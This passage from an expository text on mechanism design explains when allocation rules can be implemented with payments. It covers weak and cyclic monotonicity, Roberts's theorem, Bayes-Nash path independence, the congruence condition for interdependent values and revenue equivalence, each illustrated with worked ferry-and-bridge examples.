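For their full characterisation, they subtract each type's average value across all outcomes from its value for each outcome. This does not change which lottery a type prefers, because the value of every outcome shifts by the same amount. Comparing pairs is then enough for every rule with finitely many lotteries if and only if the resulting set of types lies on a line or becomes convex once its limit points are added. With only two outcomes, the set always lies on a line, which is why monotonicity was enough for a yes-or-no decision about a bridge, even with only two types.

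*Supplementary Material for Monotonicity and Implementability* proves, without using topology, that comparing pairs is enough to establish implementability on convex domains. The proof first extends each outcome's region to include its borders. If some type lies in all the extended regions, its values determine prices that make every cycle sum to zero. Otherwise, a flat cut can separate one region from the overlap of some of the others. Each side of the cut then has fewer outcomes or a simpler arrangement of regions, and repeating the argument shows that the rule is implementable on each side.

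The planner can then join the two halves by choosing payments that give some type on the cut the same utility in both. A straight line between types in different halves crosses the cut, and along that line the rule behaves like a monotone rule with one-dimensional types. By Myerson's argument, neither type gains by imitating the other.

One important domain that is not convex is the set of *gross substitutes* valuations, for which raising the prices of some goods never reduces demand for the others. The theorem of Ashlagi and colleagues implies that some lottery rule on this domain passes every pairwise comparison but cannot be implemented. Kushnir and Lokutsievskiy prove that every deterministic rule that passes these comparisons is implementable. Their proof uses additive valuations, in which a bundle is worth the sum of its parts. A straight line from any gross substitutes valuation to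 any additive one stays within the domain, and the region for each outcome contains an additive valuation that strongly favours that outcome.

### Roberts's theorem

Weak monotonicity and cyclic monotonicity test a rule but do not give a formula for the rules that pass. Kevin Roberts found one in 1979 for the case in which people's values can be anything at all. Mishra and Sen (2018), in *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality*, state his theorem as follows. Suppose that:

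- there are finitely many outcomes, and at least three;
- each agent's type can be any list of real numbers, one for each outcome;
- the rule is deterministic and selects every outcome for some combination of reports.

If the rule is implementable in dominant strategies, there are weights $\lambda_i\ge 0$, not all zero, and a constant $\kappa(a)$ for each outcome such that the rule always selects an outcome that maximises

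$$\sum_{i=1}^n\lambda_i\,v_i(a)-\kappa(a).$$

The rule must therefore be an *affine maximiser*, which means it maximises a weighted sum of everyone's values plus a constant for each outcome, which may be zero. If only one person has a positive weight and all the constants are zero, that person is a dictator. Without payments, dictatorship is the only possibility under Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem.

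Conversely, payments can implement a rule of this form. Suppose that, when the rule selects $a$, an agent with a positive weight receives

$$\frac{1}{\lambda_i}\Big(\sum_{j\ne i}\lambda_j v_j(a)-\kappa(a)\Big).$$

The agent's total utility is then the planner's objective divided by $\lambda_i$, so an honest report is best because it leads the planner to maximise that objective. An agent with zero weight pays nothing, and the planner must break ties without using that agent's report. If all weights equal 1 and $\kappa(a)$ is the cost of outcome $a$, these are the Clarke-Groves payments.

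The theorem's conclusion can fail when there are only two outcomes. For example, the town could build a bridge whenever at least two of three residents value it at more than 10. This rule is monotone and so implementable, but it does not maximise any weighted sum, because it ignores how far each value is above or below 10.

Limits on the possible values also allow other rules. Mishra and Sen describe an example with two agents, three outcomes $a$, $b$ and $c$, and all values between 0 and 1. The rule selects $c$ whenever the first agent prefers it to $b$ by at least $1/2$, however much the second agent prefers $b$. Otherwise it maximises the sum of values, with a handicap of 1.5 for $a$. The rule is implementable but is not an affine maximiser, because it sometimes ignores how strongly the second agent prefers $b$.

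Mishra and Sen show that a weaker version of the theorem holds under such limits if the rule is *neutral*, meaning it treats all outcomes alike. For example, a city planner choosing between an opera house, a school and a park might want a neutral rule if only the residents' values matter to her. If each agent's value for every outcome can be any number in the same open interval, a neutral implementable rule must maximise a weighted sum of values, without handicaps.

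Auctions also violate Roberts's premises. A bidder who cares only about the objects they receive is indifferent between all outcomes in which they get the same objects, which rules out many lists of values. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that this restriction allows a wider class of implementable rules. For example, Myerson's optimal auction gives the object to the bidder with the highest virtual value, which is generally not a weighted value plus a constant.

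### Cycles without quasi-linear utility

Rochet's proof adds and subtracts payments, so it relies on quasi-linear utility. *(Strong) Implementability with Transfer* (Tian and Hu, 2024) extends the cycle condition to cases with income effects.

They assume that utility always falls as the payment rises and that compensation is always possible. That is, if a type can reach a utility level with one outcome and some payment, it can reach the same level with any other outcome and a suitable payment.

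Tian and Hu follow levels of utility along a chain of types instead of adding lengths. Under a fixed rule, the utility $u$ that type $s$ gets from an honest report determines how much $s$ pays, and therefore how much utility another type $v$ would get by reporting $s$. This latter utility is denoted $\Phi(v,s;u)$. For $v$ to be honest, it must get at least this much from reporting honestly. Applying $\Phi$ again gives a minimum for a third type that might report $v$, and so on.

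After a full cycle, this process returns to the type where it started and gives a minimum utility for that type. If the minimum is higher than the utility the type started with, the constraints contradict each other. Tian and Hu prove that a rule is implementable if and only if some type has a starting level for which no cycle leads to such a contradiction. As in Rochet's proof, they construct suitable payments by taking the greatest lower bound over all chains. With quasi-linear utility,

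$$\Phi(v,s;u)=u+v(f(s))-s(f(s)),$$

so each step adds a fixed amount and the condition reduces to Rochet's.

Without quasi-linearity, the starting level can matter. Suppose the rule gives the ferry to a type with little money and the bridge to a type with plenty. If the ferry is free, the poorer type would pay up to 60 extra for the bridge. If the ferry costs 40, it would pay only 40 extra, because it has less money left. The richer type would pay up to 50 extra in either case. When the ferry is free, no bridge price works, because the extra charge must be at least 60 to deter the poorer type and at most 50 for the richer type to accept it. When the ferry costs 40, any extra charge between 40 and 50 works.

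The rule is therefore implementable, but not from every starting level of utility. Tian and Hu call a rule *strongly* implementable if suitable payments exist for every starting level, and they show that a rule has this property exactly when the cycle condition holds at every level. With quasi-linear utility, every implementable rule is strongly implementable, because the planner can add the same amount to every payment.

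Tian and Hu show that, when types and outcomes are both completely ordered and a strict form of single crossing holds, a rule is implementable if and only if it is monotone. They do not need the regularity conditions in Sinander's theorem, because the cycle condition does not require utility or the rule to be smooth.

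## Bayes-Nash conditions with many-dimensional types

In Bayes-Nash equilibrium, Ana does not know what the others will report, so she cares about the lottery that each of her reports produces on average. When types have many dimensions, marginal monotonicity becomes weak monotonicity of these average lotteries. This condition is still necessary but no longer sufficient, even for rules that never use a lottery. Suitable payments exist only if the rule also meets a consistency condition. When we calculate how much more utility one type must get than another, the answer must be the same along every path between them.

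### Weak monotonicity on average

Let $v$ be the list of Ana's values for the outcomes, and let $\bar q(v)$ be the list of interim probabilities that follow from reporting $v$. Because types are independent, adding the honesty constraints for two types $v$ and $v'$ cancels the average payments, as it did with the others' reports fixed. Implementability therefore requires

$$(v'-v)\cdot\big(\bar q(v')-\bar q(v)\big)\ge 0.$$

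If the only decision is whether to build a bridge, this condition is marginal monotonicity. With more outcomes, the chance of an outcome may fall even though Ana's value for it has risen. For example, if her value for the bridge rises by 10 and her value for the ferry rises by 30, the chance of the bridge may fall by 0.3 as long as the chance of the ferry rises by at least 0.1.

As with yes-or-no decisions, a rule can satisfy the condition on average without satisfying it for every combination of the others' reports.

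### A deterministic rule that produces a continuum of lotteries

The theorem that monotonicity on pairs of types is sufficient for implementing deterministic rules on convex domains does not extend to Bayes-Nash equilibrium. As Bikhchandani and colleagues point out, an agent who does not know the others' types faces a lottery over outcomes that depends on her own type. If the others' types can take a continuum of values, this lottery can too.

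Suppose the town has a ferry pass and a parking permit to allocate. Ana values the pass at $v_1$ and the permit at $v_2$, each between 0 and 1, and values the two together at $v_1+v_2$. Ben values each item at $u$, which is uniform between 0 and 1. Ana gets the ferry pass if $v_1+2v_2\ge 3u$ and the parking permit if $v_2\ge 3u$. Ben gets whatever she does not. The number of items he receives never falls as $u$ rises, so there are payments that make truthful reporting a dominant strategy for him.

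Ana does not know $u$, so from her point of view the chances of getting the two items are

$$\bar q(v)=\left(\frac{v_1+2v_2}{3},\ \frac{v_2}{3}\right).$$

Bikhchandani, Chatterji and colleagues (2006), in *Supplement to "Weak Monotonicity Characterizes Deterministic Dominant-Strategy Implementation"*, use the same probabilities for a planner who allocates two identical units by lottery. Here the rule is deterministic, and Ben's report replaces the lottery.

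Every pair of types passes. If two types differ by $(d_1,d_2)$, the left side of the averaged condition is

$$\frac{d_1(d_1+2d_2)+d_2^2}{3}=\frac{(d_1+d_2)^2}{3}\ge 0.$$

Now consider three of Ana's types.

| Type | Value of ferry pass | Value of permit | Chance of ferry pass | Chance of permit | Expected value if honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
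| C | 1/2 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/12 |

If type B reports A, the expected value of what it gets rises from $1/3$ to $2/3$, so A must pay at least $1/3$ more than B on average. If type C reports B, the expected value rises from $1/12$ to $1/6$, so B must pay at least $1/12$ more than C. A must therefore pay at least $5/12$ more than C. But A gains only $1/3$ in value by being honest instead of reporting C, so it would rather report C, and no payments can make honesty an equilibrium.

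The theorem for deterministic rules does not apply because the rule fails the pairwise test for some of Ben's reports. If Ben reports 0.25, Ana gets nothing when her values are $(0.5,0.1)$ but gets the ferry pass when they are $(0.2,0.3)$, even though she values the pass less in the second case. These violations cancel out when averaged over Ben's reports.

The example requires a continuum of values for Ben. If his value could only be 0.25 or 0.75, with equal probability, Ana's reports could lead to only a few different lotteries, and the theorem of Ashlagi and colleagues implies that comparing pairs would be enough. The same two types would then also fail on average, because type $(0.2,0.3)$ would get the ferry pass half the time and type $(0.5,0.1)$ never would. If Ben had a thousand possible values spread evenly between 0 and 1, some pair would still fail by a small amount, whereas no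 pair fails with a continuum.

### One graph for each agent

*Weak monotonicity and Bayes-Nash incentive compatibility* (Müller, Perea and Wolf, 2007) identifies what the averaged condition lacks. The paper assumes quasi-linear utility and independent types but allows any number of outcomes. An agent's value for an outcome can also depend on other agents' types, as in Myerson's example of a painting that may be a copy.

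Let $w(r\,|\,v)$ be the expected value, to an agent of type $v$, of the decision that follows from reporting $r$ when everyone else is honest. The average takes account of both ways in which the others' types matter, through the decision and through what the decision is worth. Adding the constraints for two types gives the general form of averaged weak monotonicity:

$$w(v'\,|\,v')-w(v\,|\,v')\;\ge\;w(v'\,|\,v)-w(v\,|\,v).$$

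Rochet's graph carries over, with expected values in the lengths of the arrows:

$$\bar\ell(s,v)=w(v\,|\,v)-w(s\,|\,v).$$

Bayes-Nash implementation needs only one graph per agent, whereas dominant strategies need a separate graph for every combination of the other agents' reports. Müller and colleagues prove that a rule is implementable in Bayes-Nash equilibrium if and only if no agent's graph contains a finite cycle of negative length. The proof follows Rochet's, and the shortest paths give payments that depend only on the agent's own report.

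This theorem still requires checking every cycle. To shorten the list, Müller and colleagues use a property they call *decomposition monotonicity*. It means that replacing an arrow by two shorter steps never increases the total length:

$$\bar\ell(s,v)\ge\bar\ell(s,m)+\bar\ell(m,v)$$

whenever $m$ lies on the straight line between $s$ and $v$.

If types are one-dimensional, this property makes it enough to check pairs of types. In any cycle, we can replace each arrow by steps between types of the cycle that are neighbours on the line, without raising the total length. The cycle returns to its starting point, so it crosses each gap between neighbours upwards as often as downwards. We can therefore match every upward step with a downward step across the same gap, and averaged weak monotonicity ensures that the two together have non-negative length.

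Müller and colleagues apply this result to one-dimensional types that satisfy *non-decreasing expected differences*, a condition that serves as single crossing. Myerson's theorem for auctions is a special case. In two dimensions, the argument fails because a cycle can return to its starting point without retracing any part of its path. The three types in the table form a triangle of this kind.

### Path independence

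For many-dimensional types, Müller and colleagues assume that the set of types is convex and that an agent's value for each outcome is linear in the agent's own type. The expected value of a report then has the form

$$w(r\,|\,v)=a(r)+\beta(r)\cdot v.$$

The list $\beta(r)$ measures how fast the expected value rises with each component of the true type. In the example of the ferry pass and the permit, $a(r)=0$ and $\beta(r)=\bar q(r)$. If values depend on the others' information, $a$ and $\beta$ include the average effect of that information. Averaged weak monotonicity becomes

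$$(v'-v)\cdot\big(\beta(v')-\beta(v)\big)\ge 0.$$

Under these assumptions, a rule is implementable in Bayes-Nash equilibrium if and only if, for every agent, it satisfies averaged weak monotonicity and $\beta$ is *path independent*, meaning that the integral of $\beta$ from one type to another is the same along every path between them.

The types along any straight line form an interval, so Myerson's argument applies to them, and by the envelope formula the utility from honest reporting must rise along the line at the rate given by $\beta$. In one dimension there is only one direct route between two types, but in two dimensions there are many, and all of them must give the same difference in utility.

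In the example, we can go from type $(0,0)$ to type $(1,1)$ by raising the value of the ferry pass first or the value of the permit first. If the ferry pass comes first, the difference in utility must be

$$\int_0^1\frac{v_1}{3}\,dv_1+\int_0^1\frac{v_2}{3}\,dv_2=\frac16+\frac16=\frac13.$$

If the permit comes first, it must be

$$\int_0^1\frac{v_2}{3}\,dv_2+\int_0^1\frac{v_1+2}{3}\,dv_1=\frac16+\frac56=1.$$

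Type $(1,1)$ cannot get both $1/3$ and 1 more than type $(0,0)$, so no payments implement the rule.

To prove that the two conditions are sufficient, Müller and colleagues first show that, when values are linear, averaged weak monotonicity implies decomposition monotonicity. They then take any cycle and divide each arrow into smaller and smaller steps along the straight line between its ends. The length of the arrow from $s$ to $v$ is at least the limit of the total length of the steps, which is

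$$w(v\,|\,v)-w(s\,|\,s)-\int_s^v\beta(r)\cdot dr.$$

Around the cycle, the first two terms cancel because each type is the end of one arrow and the start of the next. The integrals add up to an integral around a closed loop, which is zero by path independence, so the length of the original cycle is at least zero.

Path independence is also necessary, as Archer and Kleinberg show in *Characterizing truthful mechanisms with convex type spaces*. The cycle condition limits the sign of the integral of $\beta$ around any loop, because a cycle with many small steps approximates that integral. Reversing the loop's direction reverses the integral's sign, but the same limit applies, so the integral must be zero.

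Müller and colleagues reach the same conclusion through convex functions. By Rockafellar's theorem, if no cycle has negative length, there is a convex function $U$ with slope $\beta$ at every type. They then use a theorem from Krishna and Maenner's *Convex Potentials with an Application to Mechanism Design* (2001). It implies that integrating the slopes of a convex function along a smooth path gives the difference between the function's values at the two ends. The theorem covers functions with kinks, which are points with more than one possible slope. Kinks occur when a small change in the report makes the interim lottery jump.

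Mathematicians call $U$, the agent's utility from honest reporting, a *potential* for $\beta$. Path independence ensures that a potential exists, and weak monotonicity ensures that it is convex. Müller and colleagues note that neither condition implies the other. The ferry-pass rule satisfies weak monotonicity but has no potential. If Ana's chance of getting each item were instead 1 minus her value for it, each chance would depend only on her value for that item, so every path would give the same integral. But her chances would fall as her values rose, so the potential would be concave and weak monotonicity would fail.

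If $\beta$ is smooth, path independence is equivalent to Rochet's symmetry condition. According to Archer and Kleinberg, weak monotonicity then holds exactly when the matrix of derivatives is positive semidefinite, that is, when every small change in the type passes the pairwise test. The example violates symmetry because a higher value for the permit raises the chance of the ferry pass at the rate $2/3$, but a higher value for the ferry pass does not affect the chance of the permit.

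The following rule is symmetric. Ana gets the ferry pass if $2v_1+v_2\ge 3u$ and the permit if $v_1+2v_2\ge 3u$, and Ben again gets the rest. Her interim probabilities are now

$$\bar q(v)=\left(\frac{2v_1+v_2}{3},\ \frac{v_1+2v_2}{3}\right).$$

Each value affects the chance of the other item at the rate $1/3$. If type $(0,0)$ gets zero utility, the potential is

$$U(v)=\frac{v_1^2+v_1v_2+v_2^2}{3},$$

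and the average payment, $v\cdot\bar q(v)-U(v)$, happens to equal $U(v)$. For example, a type with values 0.6 and 0.3 gets the ferry pass with probability 0.5 and the permit with probability 0.4. The expected value of these chances is 0.42, and the average payment is 0.21. A lie that changes the two reported values by $d_1$ and $d_2$ costs Ana $(d_1^2+d_1d_2+d_2^2)/3$, which is positive for every lie. Honesty is therefore strictly best on average.

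No payments make honesty a dominant strategy under this rule. If Ben reports 0.4, Ana gets nothing when her values are $(0.5,0.1)$ and only the ferry pass when they are $(0.45,0.35)$, even though she values the pass less in the second case.

Archer and Kleinberg also show that if the set of types is convex, both conditions need only be checked locally. It is enough to compare each type with nearby types and to check that the integral is zero around every sufficiently small triangle with a corner at that type. A rule that is implementable in a small region around every type is therefore implementable everywhere. This is useful for algorithms, because it is often easier to see how a small change in the input affects the output than to compare two distant inputs. The results carry over to Bayes-Nash equilibrium if types are independent.

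### Efficient rules when one agent's information affects others

When each agent's values depend only on their own type, Clarke-Groves payments implement the efficient decision, however many dimensions the types have. In *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, Jehiel and Moldovanu (2001) show that the efficient decision can rarely be implemented when an agent has many-dimensional information that also affects what the outcomes are worth to others. They require only that the decision maximise total value, not that the payments balance the budget.

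Suppose the town must choose between a ferry and a bridge, and only Ana knows how good each would be. Her information consists of two numbers between 0 and 1, $s_F$ for the ferry and $s_B$ for the bridge. The ferry is worth $s_F$ to Ana and nothing to Ben. The bridge is worth $s_B$ to each of them. The town should therefore choose the ferry if $s_F>2s_B$.

Ana weighs $s_F - s_B$ against the difference in price. For her to choose efficiently, she must be indifferent whenever the two options are equally good for the town. This happens when her signals are $(0.4,0.2)$, so the ferry must cost her 0.2 more than the bridge. It also happens when they are $(0.8,0.4)$, so the ferry must cost 0.4 more. But the planner can set only one price for each outcome, so the price difference cannot be both 0.2 and 0.4.

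Jehiel and Moldovanu explain the problem with two curves in the space of signals. Along one curve, the two alternatives have equal total value. Along the other, Ana is indifferent between them, given the payments. An efficient rule is implementable only if the curves coincide. In the example, the curves are straight lines with different slopes.

Their general theorem allows several informed agents, with independent signals that have a linear effect on values. For one agent, let $\alpha_k$ be the effect of the agent's signal about alternative $k$ on the agent's own value for $k$, and let $\sigma_k$ be its effect on everyone's total value for $k$. For any two alternatives that both have a positive chance of being efficient, an efficient rule is implementable only if

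$$\frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_{k'}}=\frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_{k'}}.$$

They call this the *congruence condition*. In the example, the ferry-to-bridge ratio is 1 for the effects on Ana's own values and $1/2$ for the effects on total values.

The condition follows from path independence. The agent's utility from honest reporting rises with $s_k$ at the rate $\alpha_k\bar q_k$, so symmetry requires

$$\alpha_k\frac{\partial\bar q_k}{\partial s_{k'}}=\alpha_{k'}\frac{\partial\bar q_{k'}}{\partial s_k}.$$

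Under an efficient rule, $\bar q_k$ is the probability that alternative $k$ has the highest total value. A small increase in $s_{k'}$ changes the decision from $k$ to $k'$ only if the two are almost tied for first place. Let $m$ measure how likely such a tie is, given the agent's own signals. Then

$$\frac{\partial\bar q_k}{\partial s_{k'}}=-\sigma_{k'}m,\qquad \frac{\partial\bar q_{k'}}{\partial s_k}=-\sigma_k m.$$

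Substituting these into the symmetry condition gives $\alpha_k\sigma_{k'}=\alpha_{k'}\sigma_k$, which is the congruence condition.

The condition holds with private values, because an agent's signal then affects nobody else and $\sigma_k=\alpha_k$. It also holds if each signal affects everyone's value equally, because $\sigma_k$ is then $\alpha_k$ times the number of agents. But the weights that satisfy the condition form a set of measure zero, so weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution would almost never satisfy it. Even if it held, a slight change in one weight would usually break it. The result depends on signals being independent, and Jehiel and Moldovanu suspect that efficient rules may sometimes be implementable when signals are correlated.

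Efficiency can also fail for a simpler reason. Suppose Ana knows how much noise the bridge would cause at Ben's house, but this noise doesn't affect her. Her utility from honest reporting cannot depend on this information, and path independence then implies that her interim probabilities cannot depend on it either, although the efficient decision does.

Eric Maskin had found a related problem in auctions in 1992. Suppose a bidder's value is the sum of a personal taste for the object and an estimate of its quality, and the estimate also affects other bidders' values. A bidder with strong taste and a low estimate may be willing to pay as much as one with weak taste and a high estimate, so the planner cannot infer the estimate it needs from their choices. Jehiel and Moldovanu show that efficiency is impossible in this case even if one bidder's estimate has only a tiny effect on the others' values.

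When there are only two alternatives, the planner can still find the best implementable rule by reducing the agent's signals to one number. In the ferry example, Ana's preferences depend only on the difference $s_F-s_B$. If both signals are uniform and independent, the ferry has the higher expected total value when this difference exceeds $1/3$, so the planner should charge her $1/3$ more for the ferry. This achieves $8/9$ of the efficient rule's gain over always building the bridge. With more than two alternatives that matter to the agent, the planner generally does not know such a summary in advance and must search among all rules that satisfy both weak monotonicity and path independence.

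The difficulty largely disappears if each agent's signal is a single number. Suppose Ana's signal $s$ is between 0 and 1. The ferry is worth $s$ to her and 0.6 to Ben, and the bridge is worth $2s$ to her and $s$ to Ben. The total values are $s+0.6$ and $3s$, so the town should build the bridge if $s$ exceeds 0.3. The alternatives tie only at $s=0.3$, and one price difference is enough to make Ana indifferent there. If the bridge costs her 0.3 more than the ferry, she prefers it exactly when $s$ exceeds 0.3.

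This works because a higher signal moves Ana's preferences and the efficient decision in the same direction. Suppose instead that the ferry is worth $2s$ to Ana and 0.6 to Ben, and the bridge is worth $s$ to her and $3s$ to him. The town should again build the bridge if $s$ exceeds 0.3, but a higher signal now strengthens Ana's preference for the ferry, so no price difference can make her choose the ferry at low signals and the bridge at high ones.

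For one-dimensional signals, Jehiel and Moldovanu therefore replace the congruence condition with the monotonicity condition that $\sigma_k>\sigma_{k'}$ whenever $\alpha_k>\alpha_{k'}$. If a higher signal raises the agent's value for $k$ more than for $k'$, it must also raise the total value of $k$ more than that of $k'$. Unlike an equation, these inequalities generally still hold after small changes in the weights. If they hold for every agent and no agent's signal has the same effect on that agent's value for two alternatives, some payments implement the efficient rule for any number of alternatives. These payments do not depend on the distribution of signals, and the signals need not be independent.

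## When the rule determines the payments

If some payments implement a rule, the planner can always choose others that do too, because adding a flat subsidy leaves incentives unchanged. Sometimes the planner has much more choice than the size of that subsidy, as when Ana had only two possible values.

A rule satisfies *revenue equivalence* if, for each agent, any two payment schemes that implement it differ only by an amount that does not depend on that agent's own report. Whether such payments exist and whether they are unique in this sense are separate questions, but both can be answered using the graph of types.

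### Round trips of length zero

As before, hold the others' reports fixed and draw an arrow from type $s$ to type $v$, whose length $\ell(s,v)$ is the most that $v$ can pay beyond what $s$ pays. Let $d(s,v)$ be the length of the shortest path from $s$ to $v$, or the greatest lower bound on the lengths if there is no shortest path. Heydenreich, Müller and colleagues (2009), in *Characterization of Revenue Equivalence*, use this graph to find the exact condition for uniqueness. An implementable rule satisfies revenue equivalence if and only if, for every agent and every combination of the others' reports,

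$$d(s,v)+d(v,s)=0\quad\text{for all types } s \text{ and } v.$$

The left side is the length of the shortest round trip between the two types. Payments exist if no round trip has negative length. They are unique up to a constant if every two types also lie on round trips of length zero or arbitrarily close to zero.

To see why, add up the honesty constraints along a path from $s$ to $v$, and then along a path back. For any payments that implement the rule, this gives

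$$-d(v,s)\;\le\;t(v)-t(s)\;\le\;d(s,v).$$

If the round trip has length zero, the two limits coincide and the difference between the payments is fixed. If its length is positive, the planner can reach either limit. Charging every type $v$ the amount $d(s,v)$ implements the rule, and so does charging $-d(v,s)$. Both schemes charge type $s$ nothing, but they charge $v$ different amounts. Any weighted average of the two also implements the rule, because the honesty constraints are linear in the payments. The possible payment differences therefore fill an interval whose width is the length of the shortest round trip.

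The rule can determine the payments even when there are only three types, as in the example with types A, B and C. If type C values the bridge at 80, the cycle from A to C to B and back to A has length zero and passes through every type. The prices of 55 for the ferry and 80 for the bridge are therefore the only ones that implement the rule when doing nothing is free. If type C values the bridge at 85 instead, the cycle has length 5. The ferry can then cost anything from 55 to 60 and the bridge anything from 80 to 85, as long as the bridge costs at least 25 more than the ferry.

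For Bayes-Nash equilibrium, the same argument applies to each agent's single graph of average values, and the condition then determines only the average payments.

### Why connected types usually determine the payments

Two types that are nearly alike must lie on a very short round trip. If type $v$ gets outcome $a$ and type $v'$ gets outcome $a'$, going from one to the other and back has length

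$$\ell(v,v')+\ell(v',v)=\big(v'(a')-v(a')\big)+\big(v(a)-v'(a)\big),$$

which depends only on how differently the two types value the same outcomes. If we can get from any type to any other through small changes, these short trips link all the types together.

In a working paper of the same title, Heydenreich, Müller and colleagues (2008) prove that every implementable rule satisfies revenue equivalence if there are finitely many outcomes, values change continuously with the type, and the set of types is connected. Roughly, a connected set is one that does not split into separate pieces.

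The proof fixes a type $s$ and follows the round-trip length $d(s,v)+d(v,s)$ as $v$ varies. A small change in $v$ adds or removes at most a short detour, so the length varies continuously. Types with the same outcome pay the same amount and have the same round-trip length, so the length takes only finitely many values. A continuous function with finitely many values is constant on a connected set, and this one is zero at $v=s$, so it is zero everywhere. The same proof works for a countably infinite set of outcomes if a small change in the type changes the values of all outcomes by a uniformly small amount.

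Bengt Holmström showed in 1979 that efficient rules satisfy revenue equivalence if smooth paths connect the types. The newer theorem covers every implementable rule and does not require the paths to be smooth or the set of types to be convex. It therefore applies even when the types surround a triangular hole, where comparing pairs of types is not enough to show that payments exist.

Kim-Sau Chung and Wojciech Olszewski asked in 2007 which type spaces guarantee revenue equivalence for every implementable rule. According to Heydenreich and colleagues, their answer depends on whether the type space is *splittable*. A type space is splittable if there are two groups of outcomes, and a price for each outcome, such that some types prefer an outcome in the first group to everything in the second, the rest prefer an outcome in the second to everything in the first, and every type's preference exceeds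 some fixed margin. The planner can then let each type choose its favourite outcome and raise all the prices in one group slightly without changing anybody's choice. The old and new prices implement the same rule but differ by more than a constant. With finitely many outcomes, revenue equivalence holds for every implementable rule exactly when the type space is not splittable.

The margin must be the same for all types. Heydenreich and colleagues' restatement lets it shrink towards zero across types, which is too loose for an exact condition. Suppose Ana's value can be any number from 0 to 2 except 1. At a price of 1, every type strictly prefers either the bridge or no bridge, so the looser definition counts this as a split. Yet if the town builds for all values above 1, the price must still be exactly 1, because there are types arbitrarily close to 1 on both sides. The looser definition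 is still useful when the set of outcomes is countably infinite, because ruling out even this kind of split then guarantees revenue equivalence.

Carbajal and Müller (2017), in *Monotonicity and revenue equivalence domains by monotonic transformations in differences*, look for domains where comparing pairs of types is enough to show that payments exist, and where those payments are unique up to a constant. Their applications include public goods, auctions of several units and single-peaked preferences, where each agent has an ideal amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it.

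### A connected interval where payments are not unique

Connectedness does not guarantee that the rule determines the payments when there are uncountably many outcomes. Heydenreich and colleagues consider a supplier who divides one unit of a good among several retailers. A retailer's type is its demand $t \in (0,1]$. Its loss equals its unmet demand, which is zero if it receives at least $t$.

Suppose the supplier always gives one favoured retailer exactly what it asks for. If the retailer pays nothing, honesty is optimal, since asking for more brings no benefit and asking for less leaves demand unmet. The supplier could also pay the retailer $1-t$ for a report of $t$. A retailer with a demand of 0.7 then receives 0.3 for an honest report. If it reports 0.5, it receives 0.5 but loses 0.2 in unmet demand, which also leaves 0.3. If it reports more than 0.7, it receives less than 0.3. Both schemes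 therefore implement the rule, though their payments differ by $1-t$, which depends on the retailer's report.

The cause is a kink in the retailer's utility. For a given delivery, a slightly higher demand leaves the retailer's utility unchanged if the delivery exceeds its demand, and lowers it one for one if the delivery falls short. Under this rule, every honest retailer is at the kink. The envelope formula requires a single rate at which utility changes with the type, but any rate from 0 to $-1$ is consistent with honesty here.

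Some other rules for the same retailers do determine the payments. If the supplier divides the whole unit in proportion to reported demands, a retailer gets exactly its demand for at most one of its types, so the kink does not matter. Suppose instead that the supplier never delivers more than a retailer demands and keeps the rest. If the only other retailer demands 0.4, the first gets exactly its demand whenever that is at most 0.6, and its payments for demands of 0.2 and 0.5 can differ by anything from 0 to 0.3.

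These rules all have the same type space, so theorems about type spaces alone cannot distinguish between them, but the round-trip condition can because it applies to one rule at a time.

### Payment ranges with finitely many types

With finitely many types on a line, there are gaps between neighbouring values, and each gap leaves the planner some choice. Suppose the possible values are $v_1<v_2<\dots<v_K$, and a monotone rule gives type $v_k$ the good with probability $q_k$. The extra payment from one type to the next must satisfy

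$$v_k\,(q_{k+1}-q_k)\;\le\;t_{k+1}-t_k\;\le\;v_{k+1}\,(q_{k+1}-q_k).$$

The round trip between the two types has length $(v_{k+1}-v_k)(q_{k+1}-q_k)$, so their payment difference is unique only if they have the same chance of getting the good. If adjacent values differ by $h$, the difference between the highest and lowest types' payments can vary over a range of width $h(q_K-q_1)$.

For example, suppose Ben reports 20 and the town builds if Ana reports more than 50. If her possible values are the multiples of 10 up to 100, the bridge can cost her anything from 50 to 60. If they are the whole numbers up to 100, the range is 50 to 51. The range shrinks to 50 as her possible values get closer together.

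In the model of Pourbabaee and Echenique, where a high type's value $(b+1)/2$ exceeds a low type's value $(b-1)/2$ by 1, the round trip in agent $i$'s graph of average values has length

$$\Delta_i=\bar f_i(+1)-\bar f_i(-1).$$

Revenue equivalence therefore fails for every agent whose report affects the interim probability of building.

For example, suppose the town builds only when exactly two of the three residents say yes, and $b=1$. A yes can then cost anything from 0 to $1/4$ more than a no. If a no is free and a yes costs $p$, each resident pays $p/2$ on average, so the planner expects to collect $3p/2$. Expected revenue can therefore be anything from 0 to $3/8$, although the decisions are the same and low types get zero utility in every case. If the types formed an interval, the rule and the utility of the lowest types would determine expected revenue.

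### The most a planner can collect

Pourbabaee and Echenique give a formula for the maximum expected revenue with two types, although they call the result "revenue equivalence". A rule determines this maximum even if many payment schemes implement the rule. They assume that each agent knows their own type when deciding whether to take part, and can get zero utility by staying out.

Two constraints limit what the planner can charge. A low type must be willing to take part, so

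$$\bar t_i(-1)\;\le\;\frac{b-1}{2}\,\bar f_i(-1).$$

If $b<1$, the right side cannot be positive. The planner must then compensate low types for any chance that the town builds, because they would rather it did not. A high type must also be willing to say yes, so

$$\bar t_i(+1)\;\le\;\bar t_i(-1)+\frac{b+1}{2}\,\Delta_i.$$

The planner collects the most by making both constraints hold with equality. The low type is then honest too, because the extra charge for a yes is at the top of its permitted range. The high type is willing to take part because its utility is $\bar f_i(-1)$, which is never negative. The planner must leave high types this utility because they could otherwise say no and enjoy the good at the low type's price.

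Each agent is equally likely to be a high or a low type, so the expected payment is the average of $\bar t_i(+1)$ and $\bar t_i(-1)$. Since $\bar f_i(\pm1)=\mathbb E[f]\pm\mathbb E[f x_i]$, this average equals

$$\mathbb E[f x_i]-\frac{1-b}{2}\,\mathbb E[f].$$

Adding up over all $n$ agents gives the maximum revenue without noise:

$$R_0[f]=\mathbb E\Big[f\sum_{i=1}^n x_i\Big]-n\,\frac{1-b}{2}\,\mathbb E[f].$$

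If the town builds when exactly two of three residents say yes, it builds with probability $3/8$, and the types sum to 1 whenever it does. For $b=1$, the formula gives $3/8$, the top of the range found above. For $b=0$, it gives $3/8-9/16=-3/16$, so the planner needs an outside subsidy of at least $3/16$ on average.

### How noise reduces revenue through participation

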